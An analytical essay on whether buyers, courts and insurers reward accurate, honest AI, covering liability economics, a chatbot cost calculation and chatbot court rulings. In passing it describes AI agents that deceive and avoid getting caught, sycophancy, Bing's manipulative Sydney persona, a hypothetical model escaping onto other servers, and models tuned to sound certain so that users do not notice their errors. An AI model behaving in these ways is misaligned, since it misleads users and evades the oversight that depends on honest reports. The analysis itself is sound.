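# Do corporate buyers, courts and insurers select for reliable and honest AI?

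## How customers, courts and insurers could favour reliable and honest AI

Businesses, public bodies and private individuals choose among competing AI models, and their choices help decide which models developers keep selling, improve or drop. Any reward or penalty that makes some models or behaviours spread while others fall out of use is a selection pressure. People who study AI disagree about where this pressure leads. Some think it favours reliable and honest systems, because many of the organisations that pay for AI lose money when it makes mistakes. If an airline's chatbot misstates the refund rules, a court may hold the airline to what the chatbot wrote and make it pay the passenger. An insurer may charge the airline more the next year or refuse to cover chatbots at all. Airlines facing these bills will look for better models, and developers who want their custom will build them, even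 if nobody involved values honesty for its own sake.

Others fear that competition will select against honest AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI agents will meet all the conditions for natural selection: they will vary, later generations will resemble earlier ones, and some variants will spread faster than others. He expects the most successful agents to be deceptive and weakly constrained. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will do better whenever an undetected breach is advantageous. An agent can also spread by only appearing useful. People who train models reward the answers they believe are right, so when they are mistaken, they reward falsehoods that match their beliefs. This leads to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

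Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower, economy-wide process. In this process, firms that keep close human oversight lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI. AI systems find and exploit psychological weaknesses faster than societies learn to resist them. Consumer choice has less influence on the economy as wages and household spending decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. They also assume that what wins customers' business will diverge from what serves their interests.

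Competition sometimes favours products that serve users well, and sometimes favours products that don't. Hendrycks lists accuracy and usefulness among the traits that help an AI system spread. He grants that there are economic incentives for safety, but judges that the desire for performance outweighs them. In one of his examples, Microsoft gave Internet Explorer every advantage it could, but users left because they kept running into broken pages and security holes. Microsoft's replacement browser now shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. In another, TikTok's rivals copied its success by pushing addictive short clips onto their own users. Firms competed hard in both markets, but a browser user who sees a page fail can blame the browser and install another for free, while someone who loses an evening to short videos may not see that as a fault in the product.

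Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 began to slip into a volatile and sometimes manipulative or hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and AI vendors now usually modify their customer-facing models to keep the pattern from emerging. This looks like fairly quick selection against bad behaviour. The vendors suppressed what customers saw, but they may not have removed the disposition, meaning the model's tendency to behave that way under the right conditions. A few lines of prompting could still bring out something like Sydney in Llama 3.1 405B, an unrelated model.

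### The parties, and what a buyer might pay for

Suppose an airline puts a chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions. The *developer* is the company that trained the underlying language model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *vendor* is the software firm that adapts the model for customer service and sells it to the airline. A developer that sells directly is also a vendor. The airline is the *deployer*, since it puts the system to work and presents it to the public, and the passenger who types a question is the *user*. A *third party* is anyone the system affects who did not sell, buy or use it. If the chatbot falsely tells a passenger that a charter company has gone bankrupt, that company is a third party.

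In this arrangement, the passenger pays the airline, the airline pays the vendor, and the vendor pays the developer. A dissatisfied passenger can switch airlines but cannot choose which model her airline uses, so her dissatisfaction can reach the developer only through the airline and then the vendor.

An airline that asks for a "reliable" chatbot could mean several things. *Accuracy* is how often the system's statements are true. Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents and presents as fact, lower accuracy. An example is a 90-day refund period that appears nowhere in the airline's rules. *Honesty* is whether the system avoids asserting what it has reason to think false and avoids creating false impressions. An honest system can still make mistakes. An accurate chatbot can still mislead passengers, for example by correctly explaining how to claim a travel voucher but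 leaving out their right to cash. *Predictability* is whether the system gives the same answer to the same question and fails in ways the airline can plan for. A chatbot can be predictable without being accurate, for example if it always understates the baggage allowance by one kilogram. *Caution* is how readily the system declines to answer, admits doubt or hands the passenger to a member of staff.

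The airline will pay for accuracy wherever the chatbot's errors cost it money. Predictability lets it budget for those errors and write procedures around them. Caution reduces claims but takes up staff time, and too much of it defeats the purpose of having a chatbot. The airline's interest in honesty is mixed, because a lie that brings in complaints is expensive, but a chatbot that steers passengers from cash to vouchers without their noticing may well be profitable. So evidence that buyers reward accuracy is only weak evidence that they reward honesty.

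### Five conditions

For a fault in a model to cost that model business, or to get it fixed, five things have to hold:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone traces it to the AI system, and not to a member of staff, an outdated web page or the passenger's own misreading.
3. The cost lands on a party that chooses the model or builds it.
4. That party can tell better models from worse ones before it buys.
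5. It can act on what it knows, by switching to another model or getting the present one changed.

The effects of the five conditions multiply. If one condition fails completely, the other four create no pressure towards reliable and honest AI, and if each holds only half the time, together they create very little.

Customers and companies are more likely to notice when a chatbot promises too much than when it promises too little. If an airline's chatbot promises too much, both the passenger and the airline learn of the error when she tries to claim what she was promised and is refused. A Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada over a mistake of this kind. If the chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that her ticket is non-refundable, she usually goes away, so the airline keeps the fare and no one records a complaint.

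How easily a harm can be traced to an AI system depends on the task. A saved transcript shows what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish what part an AI system played in a rejected loan application or a bad maintenance schedule, and harder still to establish which of several firms caused the fault. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI guided by more than 100 experts, says that victims of AI harms in general can rarely connect the harm to a specific design choice, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

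### Liability as a reason for care

The standard economic account of how law assigns costs to the right party comes from the study of accidents. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) starts with an injurer who can take precautions and a victim who can't. An accident causes a loss of 100, and the injurer can spend money on care to make it less likely. The first five columns below give Shavell's figures. The last column extends them to a case where only half of victims collect damages.

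| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost, which the injurer bears if every victim collects | Injurer's cost if half of victims collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and prevents 5 in expected losses. High care would cost another 3 but prevent only another 2. Without liability, the injurer pays only for precautions, so he takes none. Strict liability makes him pay for every loss he causes, so his costs equal society's and he chooses moderate care out of self-interest.

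Even a perfect liability system leaves in place AI errors that would cost more to prevent than the harm they cause. Incomplete liability can reduce care more than proportionally. In the last column, the injurer's cheapest choice is to take no care, because moderate precaution costs him 3 and saves him only 2.5. With these figures, the injurer takes precautions only if victims collect in more than 60% of accidents. When nobody notices or traces a chatbot error, the victim does not collect.

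The firm that causes the harm must also be able to pay. A small vendor that sells to large airlines may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to cover the damages a court could order. Insurance can help if the insurer prices by risk, because the vendor then pays for its risk in this year's premium instead of facing only a distant claim that it might be unable to pay. However, being insured also gives the vendor less reason to be careful.

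### Repeat business as a bond

Lawsuits are expensive, so most disputes over an air fare don't justify one. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked whether firms would keep their promises about quality without courts. They assumed that managers want only wealth and place no value on honesty. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none of them buys its higher-quality goods again.

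A firm in this world compares two sums. If it delivers what it promised, it earns a profit of H each period for ever, which is worth H/*r* today at an interest rate of *r*. If it supplies poor quality at the high-quality price, it makes a larger profit, C, but only once, and that is worth C/(1 + *r*). It stays honest if and only if

C / H < (1 + *r*) / *r*.

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so the firm resists temptation as long as the one-time gain is less than 21 times an ordinary period's profit. But a start-up that doubts it will exist in three years behaves as though the rate were far higher, and at 50% the multiple drops to 3.

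In a perfectly competitive market, price only just covers cost, so a firm has no future profits to lose by cheating. It cheats every time, and customers who understand this refuse to pay for high quality. The prospect of losing customers keeps a firm honest only if customers pay more than the competitive price, or if the firm has sunk money into assets that would be worthless without them.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading AI model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that loses its customers' trust has few other ways to recover that money, which gives it a real reason to be careful. Price competition weakens this incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews later research and reports that reputation disciplines firms less well as competitors multiply or as their products become more alike. This is in some tension with the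 last of the five conditions. Buyers who can switch easily can credibly threaten to leave, but easy switching tends to come with price-cutting, which reduces the profit a developer would lose if they left.

Switching vendors may also achieve less than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underlie applications in many industries, so an airline that moved to a rival vendor could end up with the same model. Kulveit and colleagues worry that, in the longer term, companies will increasingly let AI systems choose their suppliers. The company that bears the losses from an error would then no longer compare the products itself.

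### When buyers cannot see quality

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers learn of bad quality instantly. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses the example of used cars to consider what happens when only the seller knows the quality of what he is selling.

Suppose cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they must offer the same price for all of them. If they offer 1, owners of cars better than 1 keep them, and the cars left for sale have an average quality of 0.5. Buyers value the average car at 0.75, which is less than the price. A lower offer drives out the best of the remaining cars. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so no one trades.

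Akerlof applied the same reasoning to dishonesty. People who pass off bad goods as good ones drive out honest sellers, and he counted that lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the cheated buyers' losses. He also described protections against this. Guarantees move the risk onto the seller, who knows the quality. Brand names let a disappointed buyer retaliate by not coming back. Licensing bodies certify doctors and lawyers.

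An airline choosing an AI model is better off than a used-car buyer in one way, because it can test two models on a thousand old passenger questions with known answers and count the mistakes. It is worse off in other ways. Developers keep private much of what they know about what went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Differences in reliability may also not show up in public test scores. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. A deployer relying on those benchmarks would have seen little difference between the models, except that the warmer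 ones were more pleasant to talk to.

### Effort goes where the measurement is

Suppose an airline can measure only some of what it wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers in this position. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. Factory workers paid by the piece likewise produce more goods of worse quality or wear out the machines.

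In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides his effort between two tasks, and the burden on him depends only on his total effort. If pay rises with results in only one task, he moves hours to that task because they earn more there, and a stronger incentive makes the shift larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the activities competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure. An employer may even do best to pay a flat wage with no performance rewards. Employers can also forbid certain conduct, or split the job so that one person does the measurable work and someone else does the rest.

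A developer judged on the customer-service industry's usual statistics is in the same position as the worker judged on test scores. Deployers can count complaints, resolved conversations and satisfaction ratings. A developer can reduce complaints by making the model right more often, or by making it sound surer of itself so that fewer passengers question a wrong answer. Both lower the count, because passengers complain only about the errors they notice. Pressure to reduce complaints therefore partly rewards concealing errors.

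However, this result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If the training that makes a model accurate also makes it honest, a buyer who pays for accuracy also gets honesty, much as teaching children to read for a test also teaches them to read novels. We would need experiments on models, rather than economic theory, to find out whether training works this way.

### Customers and third parties

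So far the injured party has been a customer. Trout divides accidents according to whether the victims are customers or strangers, and argues that markets protect customers much better. Customers include a person who follows a model's faulty advice, while strangers include an author whose copyrighted text the model reproduces. The distinction also applies to disasters, which for Trout start at $100 million. The victim is a customer if a company buys a coding agent and the agent introduces a bug that shuts down the company's platform. The victims are strangers if a model escapes onto other servers during testing and commits a string of cybercrimes.

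Informed buyers pay less for a product that may harm them, which gives firms a reason to make it safer. If a product is worth $100 to its buyer but also causes the buyer $5 of harm on average, an informed buyer will offer $95. A firm that can remove the harm for $3 can then charge $100 and come out $2 ahead, even without legal pressure. If the same harm falls on a stranger instead, the buyer pays $100 either way, so the firm earns nothing extra by spending the $3 and will do so only because of liability, regulation or conscience.

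Trout calls the models behind this argument simplistic and uses them as a starting point, which seems about right given how many qualifications he lists. Firms take too little care, and the shortfall grows as customers see less of a product's safety. Where safety research is a large up-front cost, more competitors mean fewer sales per firm to spread the cost over, and so less research. Where products are close substitutes, firms may compete for customers by making their products safer, possibly to excess. Some of the field studies he cites find that greater liability had little or no effect on product safety, and studies of whether competition makes firms pollute more contradict one another. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in what insurance can achieve. His finding that insurers have limited room to improve matters on harm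 to customers goes against that interest. His claim that they could do much more about catastrophic harm to strangers fits it, and so deserves a more sceptical reading.

Bengio and colleagues reach a similar position on AI in particular. They write that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that produces fake intimate images of real people, which harms people who neither bought nor sold it. They add that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. They say only that market dynamics "may" separate private incentives from the public interest.

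The airline's passenger does not fit neatly into either category. She is the airline's customer, and the airline has its own reasons to keep her. She has almost no relationship with the developer, and her losses matter to it only as far as they affect the airline and the airline passes them on to the developer. An airline that buys for a million passengers can run tests that no single passenger could, but she is not protected where her interests differ from the airline's.

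### Two models, one airline

The financial case for choosing a more reliable model depends heavily on the share of errors that lead to claims. Suppose, using invented figures, that an airline expects 1,000,000 chatbot conversations and can choose between two models. Model A costs $20,000 more than model B over those conversations, but it makes an error in 0.5% of them (5,000 errors), compared with 2% for B (20,000 errors). Each error that leads to a claim costs the airline $650.

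Model A prevents 15,000 errors. If every one of them led to a claim, A would save almost $10 million and the decision would take no time at all. Most errors lead to nothing, though, so the choice turns on the claim rate:

| Share of errors that lead to a claim | Claims that A prevents | Claim costs saved | Net gain from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | $97,500 | $77,500 |
| 0.2% | 30 | $19,500 | −$500 |
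| 0.1% | 15 | $9,750 | −$10,250 |

Model A pays for itself only if more than about 0.2% of errors lead to claims. Claims may not reach even this low rate. If passengers notice one error in ten, trace a fifth of those to the chatbot, and pursue a tenth of the ones they trace, these fractions multiply to a claim rate of 0.2%. The airline then saves $500 by buying the model that is wrong four times as often.

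This calculation includes passengers' losses only if they claim. If the average error costs a passenger $10 in money and wasted time, model A prevents $150,000 of harm for $20,000, yet the airline still turns it down at a claim rate of 0.1%. Some errors even save the airline money. If 1,500 of B's additional errors persuade passengers to give up a $50 refund that the airline owes them, the airline keeps $75,000, which cancels nearly all of A's advantage at the 1% claim rate.

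Lost customers and the risk of a large lawsuit also favour A. A passenger who has had a bad experience may fly with someone else. If 200 of the 15,000 passengers whom A would have spared an error leave, and each was worth $100 in profit, the lost profit alone covers the difference in price. A 2% chance that B's errors lead to a $1 million group lawsuit has an expected cost of $20,000, which is enough to justify A even without the small claims. An airline with a cautious legal department may buy A for this reason without ever working out a claim rate.

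Contracts also change these figures. If the vendor agrees to reimburse half of every claim, the airline's break-even rate doubles to about 0.4%. The airline then has less reason to choose carefully, while the vendor gains a reason to make the model more accurate. Whether the overall pressure towards accuracy gets stronger or weaker depends on which of them is better placed to improve the model.

On the same figures, a vendor can make its product less expensive for the airline by lowering the claim rate without lowering the error rate. If 1% of A's errors lead to claims, because A states its doubts and passengers check its answers, A costs the airline $32,500 in claims plus the extra $20,000, or $52,500. If B's vendor has trained it to sound certain, and only 0.1% of its errors lead to claims, B costs $13,000. The airline saves $39,500 by choosing the less accurate and less honest product.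 A manager who looks only at complaints will also believe that B is more reliable, because it led to 20 claims and A led to 50. A manager who had staff check a random sample of transcripts against the airline's own rules would find that B makes about 20,000 errors.

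## Court rulings on false statements by chatbots

The airline in that calculation is invented, but Air Canada has faced a similar situation. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is probably the best-known ruling on a company that tried to deny responsibility for what its chatbot said.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they sent in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Its answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way tickets, applied for the refund within a week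 and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The employee wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The duty followed from the relationship between a company and its customer, and the airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot. The tribunal found the reliance reasonable because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. It also accepted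 that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean, in his own words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, so the company is responsible for it as it is for any other page.

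The two flights should have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, including taxes. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The ruling carries less weight than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal decided it on written submissions from a passenger without a lawyer and an airline employee. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal made no finding on it. The conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may well have been scripted, in which case a person, not a model, wrote the false sentence. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but described the terms without producing them, so the tribunal held that it had not proved a contractual defence. A better-prepared airline with a well-drafted tariff might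 have won.

The finding of negligence also rests on little analysis. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate because the airline could not explain why customers should trust the web page over the chatbot. It did not ask how the airline had tested the chatbot or how often the chatbot was wrong, so the decision gives no guidance on how accurate a chatbot has to be. In practice the standard looks close to strict liability, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm commentary, suggests that courts may be heading that way for chatbots on companies' own websites. Under strict liability, companies would at least benefit from every error they avoided, provided that customers brought claims.

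### A clinic's chatbot in Hamm

The other ruling behind DLA Piper's suggestion comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in western Germany. In this case the parties did describe the technology. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had an AI chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. On 3 April 2025 the bot answered three differently worded questions by describing the company's two managing doctors as specialists, first in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, and then in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist. Two of the answers also praised the doctors' expertise, and all three ended by offering an appointment.

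Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the regional consumer association, sent Aesthetify a formal warning a week later, sued, and won in May 2026. Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously, so its answers did not express any human decision, and that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had built the bot and trained it on the clinic's own web pages, which contained nothing false about the doctors. The judges held that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to talk to customers, and that the company had enough control over it to be responsible for the results. They cited as proof of control how easily Aesthetify had got the bot reprogrammed after the complaint.

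The court ordered Aesthetify not to repeat the three claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered the company to pay the association €260 for the cost of the association's warning letter. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

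A patient who wrongly believes she is seeing a specialist has no reason to complain, but German law lets registered consumer associations sue over misleading business practices without identifying an injured customer. If these associations look for false chatbot answers, errors can lead to claims even when no customer notices them.

Aesthetify, which deployed the chatbot, bore the cost. The judgment does not order Curia Consulting to pay anything, and the developer of the underlying model plays no part in it. Aesthetify may have been able to recover its losses from its vendor, depending on their contract.

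### Google's AI Overviews in Munich and Berlin

When a developer publishes its model's output itself, it can bear the cost of a false statement directly rather than through a customer's contract. The Munich case concerns Google's AI Overviews, short texts that a language model generates above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a local publishing house into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Accepting the suggestion produced an overview that began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices, and linked it and a subsidiary to subscription traps and to companies with which they had no connection. The first source listed in the overview, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

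The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ruled for the publishers on 28 May. German law distinguishes between directly infringing someone's rights and merely contributing to the infringement. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice put search engines in the second group. Search engines need to act only when someone notifies them of an obvious violation, because they cannot vet every page they list and the internet would be unusable without them.

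The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating overviews differently. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, ended with advice on what to do, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone decides whether to offer the feature and has influence over its algorithms. It can also check an overview against its source pages, whereas it could never check the truth of the whole web. People don't need overviews to find their way around the internet, since they can use the links. The judges also worried that if Google were not liable for a sentence that no website had published, the victim would have nobody to sue.

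At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can check it by following the links. The court accepted that users can check it. But a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research, and German courts have long applied this rule to newspaper headlines that people read without buying the paper. The overview was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone thought they had to verify it line by line.

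The interim injunction, an order that applies before any full trial, forbids Google from repeating eight listed claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, for Google's managers, detention of up to six months. Google must pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers did not ask for damages, and they lost on two further claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) draws a general principle from the ruling, that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for its output. That goes a little further than the judgment, because the Munich judges left open whether Google's duty to check an overview should begin only when someone complains. They left this open because these publishers had complained twice.

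The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that Google plans to appeal and regards the case as one of "specific and narrow errors". No decision on an appeal has been reported.

On 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court described the same feature in nearly opposite terms. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to overviews that named its brands and listed cheaper imitations of them. The judges rejected the company's application. They held that a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. They also held that Google has no decisive influence on the text's content, which depends on what third parties have published.

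The Berlin case raised a different legal question from the Munich one. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint. The Berlin judgment rests on trademark use and does not settle who is liable for a false statement, although The Decoder describes it as reaching the opposite conclusion and limiting Google's liability to that of an indirect contributor. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison, argues that the two rulings are compatible because the Berlin overviews largely repeated the search results, while the Munich overviews added claims that no source had made.

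That reconciliation plausibly explains the two outcomes, although the courts' descriptions of how much control Google has are hard to square. If higher courts adopt it, they will reward models that stick to their sources, which is a narrower quality than accuracy. An overview that repeats a false claim from a web page would carry less legal risk for Google than one that combines several true pages into a false conclusion.

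Other German courts have considered the question. Vetrugno lists a Frankfurt ruling of September 2025 that accepted in principle that Google could be liable for overviews under competition law. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* adds that the surgeons who brought the case lost, and that the judges classed overviews as search results under EU rules on dominant platforms. Later that month, a Hamburg court applied the law of personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, wrote in late October that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. One is evidently the Munich court. The other seems most likely to be the Hamburg court, but that is a guess, and Forrester may have meant a newer ruling.

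### Fault and warnings in American defamation law

The Munich court could issue its order without deciding whether Google had been careless, because German law does not require fault for such an injunction. American defamation law does require fault, which is a major reason OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The lawsuit was real but did not involve him. The judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, a win without a trial, on three main grounds. First, no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the link he gave it, OpenAI's terms and the product's interface warned of errors, and he already had material about the real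 lawsuit. He soon established that the story was false and never published it. Second, Walters had not shown fault. OpenAI presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, while Walters presented none on what a careful developer would have done differently. The judge rejected the idea that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself. Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

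The warnings therefore mattered, but the case does not establish a general rule that a disclaimer protects the developer, because this reader did not believe the output. If a bank had refused Walters a loan because of the output, the first and third grounds would have been much weaker, though the second would still have been a problem for him. Under a fault standard, a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages for the errors that remain, so it has little legal reason to do more than that. A court that measures care partly by what competitors do will also require more only as the industry improves.

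Two suits against Google may test how courts rule when people believe an AI's false statements. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's models falsely connected him with sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026 the court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google*. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the refusal does not establish what Google did. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued because an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The company claims that it lost customers as a result, the kind of loss Walters could not show, and is seeking more than $100 million. *Wolf River Electric v. Google* was still pending at the end of 2025, with no ruling on whether Google had defamed the company.

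According to DLA Piper, no US court had ruled on a case quite like Air Canada's by June 2026. A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly to blame. The law rules out the argument that Air Canada and Aesthetify tried, but it does not determine how a court should divide a loss between developers and deployers.

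### When the vendor answers directly

*Mobley v. Workday* is about discrimination, not false statements, but it addresses whether a vendor can avoid liability by attributing decisions to its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen candidates, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

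In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main claims against Workday to go ahead. American anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and the judge held that Workday could count as one if employers had delegated to it the task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A spreadsheet vendor would not be an agent merely because an employer used its software to sort applicants. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty, but neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

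If the theory holds up, a single vendor could face claims from applicants to all its customers at once. That would matter a good deal for the selection of AI systems, because each employer sees only its own rejections and has little reason to investigate them. But the theory does not transfer easily to chatbots, because it rests on statutes that name agents and on employers having handed over a task they used to perform themselves. A passenger who relies on an airline's chatbot has no comparable statute under which to sue the vendor.

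### Who paid, and how much

| Case | Result so far | Money | Did a warning or the chance to check help the firm? | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Passenger won | C$812.02 | No | Deployer |
| Hamm | Consumer association won, further appeal allowed | €260 plus legal costs | No | Deployer |
| Munich | Publishers mostly won, Google plans to appeal | No damages, 80% of court costs, fines if Google repeats the claims | No | Google, as developer and deployer |
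| Berlin | Google won | None | Links to sources counted in its favour | The perfume company |
| *Walters* | OpenAI won | None | Yes, along with other grounds | OpenAI had to defend the suit |
| *Starbuck* | Court refused to dismiss | Undecided | Undecided | Google, if it loses |
| *Wolf River* | Pending at the end of 2025 | Undecided | Undecided | Google, if it loses |
| *Mobley* | Main claims going ahead | Undecided | Not at issue | Workday, the vendor, if it loses |

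Excluding legal costs, the payments these courts have ordered come to well under €1,000. An airline would not change its software supplier to save C$812. If the rulings influence behaviour, it must be through legal fees, publicity, and the prospect of larger or more numerous claims. The German fines could be much larger, but they apply only if the same firm repeats the same claims.

In both cases about a company's own chatbot, the deployer lost. The deployer at least chooses the system, so liability fell on a party that could act on it. Neither ruling required the vendor or the developer to contribute. The developer is directly exposed to claims only when it publishes the output under its own name, as Google does with AI Overviews and OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In those cases the injured party is often a third party, such as the publishers in the Munich case, who won a remedy that no dissatisfied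 customer could have obtained for them.

### What the firms changed

A firm that loses a case like these can buy a more accurate model, have a person review sensitive answers, add a stronger disclaimer or remove the chatbot. Only the first directly rewards a developer for accuracy. Human review may catch errors without affecting which model the firm buys. A disclaimer doesn't correct the errors, but it shifts the risk to the user if the courts accept it. Removing the chatbot protects customers from its false answers, but it takes business away from developers regardless of how accurate their models are.

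The firms' known responses were mostly smaller than any of these and came before the judgment. A year before the tribunal ruled, Air Canada wrote that it had noted the issue so that it could update its chatbot. Two days after the decision, Belanger (2024) found no chatbot on the airline's website (*Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*, Ars Technica). The airline may have decided to withdraw the chatbot, but there may be other reasons it was missing.

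Aesthetify switched its bot off as soon as the warning letter arrived. It then had the bot reworked, with an instruction to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist and a filter that suppressed the word in answers. The court accepted that the bot could no longer make the false claims. But the filter would also stop the bot from telling patients that some of the doctors the clinic employed were qualified specialists, which the clinic had advertised, apparently correctly. There is no sign that Aesthetify changed the underlying model, or that the model became less likely to invent a qualification that the filter does not cover.

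Google told the Munich court that the offending text had disappeared after a revision by machine learning. Later overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The correction helped the publishers, but it is impossible to tell whether it reflects any general improvement, since overviews vary from one search to the next. Google has kept to its position in public, repeating after the ruling that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

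Neither correction ended the German lawsuits. To remove the risk of repetition, a German defendant normally has to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statement reappears. Aesthetify and Google both changed the output but declined to sign, perhaps for ordinary legal reasons such as not wanting to concede the point. But signing is also riskier for a company that cannot predict what its system will produce. The Munich judges made a similar point, noting that even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would show the claims again. German procedure therefore puts firms with unpredictable systems at a disadvantage, which they can reduce with a more predictable model or, as Aesthetify did, a crude filter.

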